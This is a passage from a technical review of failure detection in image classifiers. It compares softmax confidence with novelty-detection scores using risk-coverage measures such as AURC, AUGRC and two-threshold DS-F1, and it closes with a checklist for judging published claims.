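Cross-entropy is better on near novel images in every row. On far ones, CutMix is better with OpenMax or the nearest-neighbour score, and the DS-F1 ranking reverses in the same two cases. CutMix is therefore the better choice for someone who expects far novel inputs and can choose the familiarity score. The CutMix results varied a lot between training runs. CutMix's AURC on known classes averaged 68.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 7.1, which is about the same as the difference between that average and cross-entropy's 61.6.

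### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Li, Sha and colleagues paired the softmax baseline with 18 other scores, using a small convolutional network for CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer for ImageNet. The table compares softmax alone with the best of these pairs in each test, with DS-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Test | DS-AURC, softmax alone | DS-AURC, best pair | DS-F1, softmax alone | DS-F1, best pair |
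|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 202.4 | 196.5 | 67.42 | 67.67 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 367.6 | 313.1 | 57.03 | 59.16 |
| ImageNet, near | 241.4 | 226.2 | 70.55 | 70.70 |
| ImageNet, far | 98.1 | 77.3 | 79.05 | 79.60 |

A second score lowered DS-AURC by 15% to 21% on far novel images but by only 3% to 6% on near ones. DS-F1 hardly changed except on far images for CIFAR-100. These results are the best of 18 attempts, chosen on the test data, so they overstate the improvement a developer should expect.

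A score that performs poorly alone can still be useful when paired with another. The Gram score, which detects unusual correlations among a network's internal features, had the worst single-score AURC on CIFAR-100's far images, at 549. Paired with softmax, it had the best DS-AURC, at 313. A strength of the two-threshold test is that it can reveal when a score contains information softmax lacks.

On near novel images, better training helped more than adding a second score. With softmax alone, SURE+, a training recipe from the same study, lowered DS-AURC on CIFAR-100 from 202 to 173 and raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. The study reports that SURE+ was also best by both measures on ImageNet for most of the scores tested. However, the lowest DS-AURC on ImageNet's near images was 139.8, from a network trained with another method, PixMix, and paired with the Mahalanobis score. The best SURE+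 result was 144.7. By DS-F1, the SURE+ system was better, at 78.0 compared with 77.3 for PixMix, so the two measures can rank systems differently.

### Are two scores never worse than one?

Li, Sha and colleagues prove that DS-F1 is never lower than the best F1 from one score, and that DS-AURC is never higher than the corresponding AURC. When one threshold is low enough to accept every input, only the other score affects the decision. The pairs of thresholds therefore include every single-score system, so the best pair can't do worse than the best single-score system.

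This guarantee comes from the search, so it would hold even if the second score were random numbers. Random numbers could even appear to help, because some pair of thresholds will reject a few failures by luck. DS-AURC repeats the search at every coverage, using the true labels of the test images each time. Li, Sha and colleagues accept that the result is an "optimistic bound". Ordinary AURC does not involve this search, because a single score fixes the order in which the filter accepts inputs.

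One of the paper's tables contradicts the guarantee. Using softmax for confidence and ViM for familiarity gave a DS-F1 of 67.5 on near images, but swapping the two roles gave 47.3. The rule requires both scores to reach their thresholds, so swapping them can't change the best achievable DS-F1, and softmax alone reaches 67.4. The threshold search probably didn't include ViM thresholds low enough for every input to pass.

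An operator has to choose thresholds before seeing the test data. To imitate this, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using validation images from CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as novel inputs, then tested them on other CIFAR-100 images and handwritten digits. Their familiarity score was ReAct, which limits unusually large internal activations before computing a score from the logits.

| How the thresholds were chosen | F1, softmax alone | F1, ReAct alone | DS-F1, both |
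|---|---|---|---|
| On validation images, measured on the same images | 31.5 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| On validation images, measured on test images | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| On test images, measured on the same images | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

With realistic thresholds, DS-F1 was 26.0, below the 31.9 that the standard calculation would give. The pair still beat both single scores, which is better evidence for using two scores than the proof is. But its lead over ReAct shrank from 1.6 points to 1.1, and this was a single experiment with one pair of scores and one kind of novel image. The best confidence threshold also fell from 0.93 on the validation images to 0.37 on the test images. An evaluator should therefore report results at thresholds fixed in advance, and treat DS-F1 and DS-AURC as upper limits on what two thresholds could do.

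A filter with two thresholds accepts any input that passes both tests, however narrowly, and rejects any that fails either. The best filter in the analysis by Franc and colleagues instead adds the two quantities, so high confidence can make up for slight doubt about familiarity. With good enough scores, such a sum can beat every pair of thresholds, so results measured with two thresholds aren't an upper limit on what two scores could achieve.

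### Why far novel images scored worse than near ones

Far novel images should be easier to reject than near ones, and on ImageNet they were. On CIFAR-100 they were harder, with a softmax-only DS-AURC (lower is better) of 368, compared with 202 for near images. Li, Sha and colleagues say this is because researchers have mostly designed their methods for far images and made less progress on near ones, but that would predict better results on far images.

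The number of images is a better explanation. Both studies take their novel data from OpenOOD, a standard collection of outlier tests. For CIFAR-100, Franc and colleagues list 9,000 and 6,526 images in OpenOOD's two near sets, and 70,000, 33,773, 26,032 and 5,640 in its four far sets. The average far set is more than four times as large as the average near set, and the far sets together have almost nine times as many images as the near sets.

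Suppose a filter accepts 5,400 of 9,000 known-class images, including 540 misclassified ones, and 20% of novel images, whether near or far. With a near set of average size (7,763 images), its risk is 30%. With a far set of average size (33,861 images), its risk is 60%, although the filter rejects the same share of novel images in both cases.

Measures that ignore the number of novel images show little difference between near and far ones. In the tests by Li, Sha and colleagues, the softmax baseline's outlier AUROC was 80.8% on near images and 79.3% on far ones, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on that number, fell from 84.0% to 66.7%. The contrast between measures is clearest for the nearest-neighbour score. Averaged over the datasets of each kind, its area under Franc and colleagues' risk curve was 13.6% for near images and 12.4% for far ones, so it handled far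 images slightly better. But its single-score AURC in the other study was worse for far images, at 347 compared with 221 for near ones.

Difficulty may explain a small part of the gap for softmax, whose area was 13.0% for near images and 14.2% for far ones, but the difference in the number of images must explain most of it. On ImageNet, the near sets contain 54,879 images and the far sets 31,509, so number and difficulty both favour the far images. Weighting the near and far sets equally before computing DS-AURC would separate the two effects.

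### Choosing among these measures

AUGRC remains the better single measure when misclassified and novel inputs both count as failures and the evaluator can set a plausible share of novel inputs. The measures in this table suit narrower purposes.

| Measure | What it rewards | Changes with the share of novel inputs? | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classification rate at a fixed false positive rate | Accepting correct predictions within a limit on novel inputs | No | The operator has such a limit, and errors on known classes matter less |
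| OpenAUC | Accuracy, and ranking correct predictions above novel inputs; nothing for rejecting misclassified inputs | No | Comparing open-set classifiers when the novel share is unknown |
| Area under risk against true-positive rate | Low AURC on known classes and high outlier AUROC, including confidence in wrong answers | No | The costs are known but the novel share isn't; report P(correct > novel) as well |
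| DS-F1 | Accepting many correct predictions and few failures at the best pair of thresholds | Yes | Finding out whether a second score could help at one operating point; confirm with thresholds fixed in advance |
| DS-AURC | Low risk at every coverage of known inputs, with the best thresholds for each | Yes | Exploring which scores complement each other, with the novel share held fixed |

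## Running the comparison and reading the results

In a fair comparison of confidence scores, only the score changes. In practice, the classifier's training or the amount of tuning often changes too, and even the number of digits the software keeps can affect which score performs best.

### Holding the classifier fixed

In FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues used one convolutional architecture per dataset: a small network for SVHN, VGG-13 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 for the other three. They also tested some of the scores with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. When a method changes how the classifier trains, as DeepGamblers does, they count that change as part of the method.

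Monte Carlo dropout needs a network trained with dropout, and training with dropout can itself change the accuracy. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) trained nearly all their networks with the same dropout setting and left dropout on at test time only for the Monte Carlo scores. They point out that some earlier studies took the softmax baseline from a network trained without dropout, so the training could have caused part of the difference between the scores.

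Jaeger and colleagues instead used their tuning images to decide, separately for each score, whether to train with dropout. Each score therefore had a classifier that suited it, but the scores no longer shared one. On CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline had an AURC of 70.2 with a network that was 75.1% accurate, and the maximum logit had an AURC of 87.6 with one that was 73.3% accurate (AURCs are multiplied by 1,000 throughout this section). The lower accuracy alone raises the best attainable AURC by about 5, so the choice of score doesn't explain the whole gap. Results from separate classifiers show which complete system is better, so finding out which score is better requires a shared classifier.

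### Tuning and repeated runs

For the transformer, Jaeger and colleagues tried six learning rates, trained one network with each, and kept the rate with the lowest AURC on the tuning images. The transformer is 98.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, so it makes only about 12 errors on 1,000 images. An AURC based on 12 errors is noisy, which makes the choice of learning rate partly luck. Repeating only the final training doesn't reveal this variation, so an evaluator with enough compute should repeat the tuning as well.

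The metric used to tune a detector also matters. Both Kim and colleagues and Li, Sha and colleagues tuned novelty detectors by outlier AUROC, then compared them by AURC on pooled failures. Their results show how the detectors perform when tuned in the usual way, but the detectors may perform better if tuned for the pooled task.

Most FD-Shifts results are averages over five training runs. Jaeger and colleagues used ten for CAMELYON-17, where results varied a lot, and only two for BREEDS. The tests by Kim and colleagues show why repeated runs are necessary. On their CIFAR set, CRL, a training method designed to improve the ranking of predictions, lowered the mean AURC from 773 to 770. The standard deviations over five runs were 13 for the softmax baseline and 22 for CRL. The difference therefore has a standard error of about 11, so an improvement of 3 is no evidence that CRL helps.

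### Why softmax needs 64 bits

With two classes, the softmax score of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two logits. Software usually stores this score as a 32-bit number, which holds about seven decimal digits, so the score rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. Photographs with gaps of 20 and 30 then get the same score, and their order is lost. With 64-bit numbers, this happens above a gap of about 37.

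Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and the softmax baseline became much worse. To their surprise, the problem persisted at 32 bits, the usual setting.

| Network and test images | Scores rounded to 1 at 32 bits | Failure AUROC, 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits | AURC, 32 bits | AURC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 91.98% | 93.73% | 93.73% | 5.62 | 5.62 |
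| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 69.30% | 85.85% | 94.90% | 3.48 | 0.95 |
| Transformer, BREEDS | 52.6% | 72.65% | 88.88% | 94.35% | 4.56 | 1.89 |
| Transformer, iWildCam | 14.9% | 75.97% | 80.35% | 80.38% | 177.8 | 177.0 |

The problem affects the transformer most on datasets where it is accurate and very confident. On CIFAR-10, four fifths of its predictions tie for the highest confidence score at 32-bit precision.

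This rounding can reverse a comparison. On the same CIFAR-10 images, the transformer's failure AUROC is 92.8% with the maximum logit and 90.4% with the Mahalanobis score. Both beat softmax when it is computed in 32-bit precision, but not when it is computed in 64-bit. A researcher who didn't know about the rounding could publish either score as an improvement over softmax.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them all by a constant before applying softmax. Division can change the order of the scores when there are more than two classes, so conversion is cleaner. Counting how many scores equal exactly 1 is a quick way to check for the problem.

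### What FD-Shifts found

With softmax computed in 64 bits, no published method in FD-Shifts beat the two softmax baselines across the full range of failures. These baselines are the plain softmax score and its average over dropout runs. On ordinary and shifted images, one of them was generally the best score or close to it.

However, an operator has to choose between them in advance, and a poor choice can greatly worsen the results. For the transformer on ordinary tissue images, dropout averaging had the better AURC, 0.05 compared with 0.09 for plain softmax. On tissue from new hospitals, its AURC was 304, while that of plain softmax was 62.5. Most of this difference came from classification accuracy on the new tissue, which was 60.5% with dropout averaging and 83.4% for the network behind plain softmax.

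Some published methods beat softmax on individual datasets. With the convolutional networks, the DeepGamblers abstain score had an AURC of 4.08 on ordinary tissue images, far better than softmax's 10.1. But on images from new hospitals, its AURC was 218, worse than softmax's 143. ConfidNet beat softmax on both sets of tissue images, with AURCs of 5.04 and 132, but on ordinary iWildCam photographs its AURC was 143 and softmax's was 62.3. Testing either method only on ordinary tissue images would have shown a large improvement over softmax.

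DeepGamblers was more useful as a training method. When Jaeger and colleagues trained with it but ranked predictions by dropout-averaged softmax, they got the best AURC of the 12 scores on the ordinary images of BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

The next table compares softmax with two novelty detectors on the transformer. The novel-class rows leave out misclassified inputs, as described earlier.

| Test images | Softmax baseline | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
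|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, ordinary | 1.89 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (near novel) | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers (far novel) | 456 | 452 | 470 |
| SVHN against held-out digits (near novel) | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 (far novel) | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

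The Mahalanobis score was worse than softmax on all 12 tests with known classes and better on 8 of the 11 with novel ones. Its gains are larger than they look because AURC cannot reach zero in these tests. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the lowest attainable AURC is about 189, so going from 238 to 219 removes almost two fifths of the avoidable AURC.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that novelty detectors lead on far novel classes but lose their advantage on near ones, except for the Mahalanobis score on SVHN. In their rankings, however, the Mahalanobis score also came first among the nine transformer scores on near novel classes for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But it ranked below softmax on house numbers for both of these classifiers and came last on the animals held out of iWildCam, so how near or far the novel classes are doesn't reliably predict which score will rank highest.

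On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score's failure AUROC is 4.5 points lower than softmax's on misclassified inputs (90.4% against 94.9%) and 1.0 point higher on near novel ones (98.2% against 97.2%). The transformer makes about 110 errors on the 9,000 ordinary test images, so the two scores would perform equally well overall if about 500 near novel images were added, making up 5% of the inputs. On CIFAR-100, where the transformer makes more errors, this break-even share is about 20%. Softmax is the better choice for an operator who expects the share of novel inputs to be below break-even.

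FD-Shifts also tested whether different measures of uncertainty suit different failures. Mutual information, which measures how much the dropout runs disagree, should work best on novel classes if it captures uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data. Expected entropy, the average uncertainty within each run, should work best on ordinary images. Expected entropy did better on ordinary images, but mutual information had no matching advantage on novel classes. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network tested against house numbers, mutual information had an AURC of 453, worse than the 429 for expected entropy.

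The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, replacing the convolutional network with the transformer cut softmax's AURC from 70.2 to 14.2, while the best of the 12 scores for the convolutional network reached only 66.3. Most of the gain came from accuracy, which rose from 75.1% to 91.6%, whereas failure AUROC rose only from 87.4% to 90.3%.

These results cover a limited set of networks and methods. The convolutional networks were small even for their time, and the methods all date from 2022 or earlier. Only four of the scores came from research on novelty detection: the maximum logit, its dropout average, DeVries and Taylor's 2018 learned confidence score, and the Mahalanobis score. Jaeger and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score only on the transformer, and they did not test energy scores, nearest-neighbour scores or deep ensembles.

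### Which findings survive AUGRC

Traub and colleagues rescored the convolutional networks with AUGRC and confirmed the main result that no score consistently beat softmax. Dropout averaging improved softmax in most tests.

The trade-off between detecting misclassified inputs and detecting novel ones also appeared under AUGRC. The maximum logit was better than softmax on 7 of 9 novel-class tests. On known classes, it tied with softmax on the tissue images and was worse everywhere else. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, for example, its AUGRC was 65.6, compared with 54.6 for softmax (lower is better).

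DeepGamblers still did well on ordinary tissue images (3.46 compared with 8.13 for softmax) and badly at new hospitals (124 compared with 91.3). The changes were mostly in the order of scores with similar results, as in the earlier bootstrap study. It is therefore safe to conclude that softmax is hard to beat across many kinds of failure, but not that a particular method ranks third on CIFAR-10.

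Traub and colleagues did not rescore the transformer, but AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC, and FD-Shifts reports both. On BREEDS, the resulting AUGRC is about 1.4 for softmax and 3.3 for the Mahalanobis score on ordinary images, and 69 and 96 on new subtypes. On CIFAR-10 with near novel classes, it is 147 for softmax and 144 for Mahalanobis, where the lowest possible value is 140. The Mahalanobis score therefore still does worse than softmax on known classes and slightly better on these novel ones.

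### Do deep ensembles do better?

Kim and colleagues found that a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, did beat softmax. On both of their pooled test sets, their ensemble of five networks had the lowest AURC of all the methods they tested. The table also gives the best attainable AURC, calculated from the accuracies and image counts.

| Test set and method | Accuracy on known classes | AURC | Best attainable AURC | Excess AURC |
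|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR set, softmax baseline | 74.4% | 773 | 697 | 76 |
| CIFAR set, ensemble | 79.5% | 732 | 683 | 49 |
| ImageNet set, softmax baseline | 81.1% | 586 | 510 | 76 |
| ImageNet set, ensemble | 84.3% | 570 | 497 | 73 |

On the ImageNet set, about three quarters of the gain comes from the lower minimum, which depends only on accuracy. On the CIFAR set, about two thirds comes from better ranking, but the random-noise inputs may account for much of that. The ensemble separated noise from known classes with an AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 72.1% for a single network. On novel images that resemble the known classes, the ensemble scored 75.5% and the single network 72.2%.

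Kim and colleagues built only one ensemble per test set, so their results don't show how much its AURC would vary. Outlier Exposure, which adds outside images to the training data of a single network, had AURCs of 740 and 576. Both are within one of Outlier Exposure's standard deviations of the ensemble's result. The ensemble needs no outside images, but it takes five times as much compute to train and run.

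Several methods designed for outlier detection were worse than softmax. On the ImageNet set, ReAct had an AURC of 618, OpenMax 621 and a fine-tuned energy method 625. All three were also worse at ranking misclassified inputs.

### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores on six kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. They used only known classes and measured failure AUROC and the share of errors missed at a false alarm rate of 20%. No score consistently beat softmax on either measure, and the methods that need less computation gave the same result on two other network architectures.

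The ensembles were generally more accurate than single networks but not consistently better at ranking their remaining errors. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, whose measure, AURC, also depends on accuracy. On images of kidney cells, for example, an ensemble raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2%. If failure AUROC stayed at 80%, AUGRC would fall from about 101 to 94. An operator would have fewer silent failures, even though the confidence score ranked failures no better.

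Bernhardt and colleagues avoided risk-coverage measures because they wanted to compare scores rather than classifiers. Using them is also reasonable, but readers should know which comparison a paper makes before concluding that ensembles do or don't help.

Some of the six datasets give more reliable comparisons than others. The breast ultrasound test set has only about 156 scans, compared with 42,670 images in the retina test set. A typical network misclassifies about 40 of the ultrasound scans, so modest differences between scores on that dataset could easily be chance. TrustScore compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It did well on some datasets but was clearly worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's internal features separated the classes less cleanly.

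The results of *SpatialUQ* (2026), a more recent chest X-ray comparison, seem to differ from those of Bernhardt and colleagues but can't confirm or contradict them, because the study defines failure differently. It calculates a Brier score for each of 25,596 images, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the truth, and counts the worst quarter as failures, whether or not the predicted label is wrong. The failure rate is therefore 25% however good the classifier is. With failures defined this way, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.780, Monte Carlo dropout only 0.536, and a combination of several scores 0.871.

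### Newer scores and larger models

Li, Sha and colleagues tested many of the scores that FD-Shifts lacks, using misclassified and novel images together. Besides the two-threshold results described earlier, they report AURC for each score alone on the same two networks, again counting coverage on known classes.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
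| Softmax baseline | 241 | 98 | 203 | 368 |
| KLM | 249 | 93 | 306 | 525 |
| Mahalanobis | 252 | 99 | 340 | 465 |
| Nearest neighbour | 261 | 103 | 221 | 347 |
| ReAct | 291 | 132 | 214 | 336 |
| Maximum logit | 303 | 157 | 204 | 346 |
| Energy | 356 | 214 | 206 | 346 |

On ImageNet, softmax was the best of 19 scores with near novel images and second to KLM with far ones. On CIFAR-100, 5 of the other 18 scores beat it with near images and 12 with far ones. The far images there greatly outnumber the known ones, which favours scores that detect novelty well. KLM, the best score with far ImageNet images, was among the worst on CIFAR-100. Some newer scores therefore beat softmax on particular tests, but none beats it on all of them.

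*ShiftGuard* found a similar pattern on known classes in November 2026. For one ten-class image classifier, the distance between an input's features and those of the training data helped to detect errors, but less than the softmax score did. Combining that distance with softmax and entropy gave worse error detection than softmax alone, so adding a second source of information can make detection worse, at least for this classifier.

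Many results for larger pretrained vision models still use the outlier AUROC. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports averages over four sets of novel images of 88.2% for the maximum logit and 82.0% for softmax, with a classifier that is 79.4% accurate on ImageNet. If both scores separated correct predictions from novel images equally well, the maximum logit would have to rank misclassified inputs above novel ones about 30 percentage points more often than softmax does to produce this lead. The maximum logit is therefore probably better at detecting novelty here. But these figures don't measure how well it detects misclassified inputs, which softmax did better in the pooled ImageNet tests.

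These studies don't establish whether softmax remains hard to beat for vision-language and language models. A language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes and can spread its probability over many phrasings of the same answer, so the baseline needs a new definition. UtilityBench doesn't answer the question either, because its main comparison gives every answer the same confidence. The softmax result is still a good reason to include a simple probability-based baseline when evaluating these models, but it doesn't imply that the baseline will outperform other methods.

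### Checking a published claim

These questions help to judge a claim that a new method detects failures better:

1. **What counts as a failure?** It should be a wrong prediction. A cut-off on the Brier score or an outlier label measures something else.
2. **Which failures are in the test?** Look for misclassified, shifted and novel inputs, and for the share of each. If one kind is missing, the claim applies only to the others.
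3. **Do the methods share a classifier?** If not, the paper should report accuracy and use a measure that counts it, such as AUGRC.
4. **Did the softmax baseline get a fair chance?** It needs 64-bit precision and the same training options as the new method. Be suspicious if a very accurate network has an unusually low softmax AUROC.
5. **How did the researchers choose the settings?** They should have used separate tuning data, with no images from the novel test classes. It also helps to know how many settings they tried for each method and which measure they used to choose.
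6. **Is the difference larger than the variation between training runs?** Check the number of failures as well as the number of images. A test set of 10,000 images contains only about 120 errors if the classifier is 98.8% accurate.
7. **Does the result depend on the mix of shifted inputs?** *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tests an ImageNet classifier on 15 kinds of corruption at three intensities. Its error rate ranges from 24.7% on slightly brightened images to 93.0% on images with heavy impulse noise, so an average over corruptions can hide large differences. The study also keeps all corrupted copies of a photograph in the same part of the data, which prevents near-duplicates from appearing in both tuning and test sets.
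8. **Is the improvement in ranking or only in calibration?** Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models with the same ranking, one well calibrated and one overconfident. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both had a failure AUROC of 0.82. Better calibration alone would not have helped a filter reject more errors.
9. **Does the threshold still work on shifted inputs?** Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 to keep selective risk at or below 15%. The limit held on ordinary test images but began to fail as the corruption became more severe. A paper that promises a particular error rate should show what happens to it under the shifts an operator expects.
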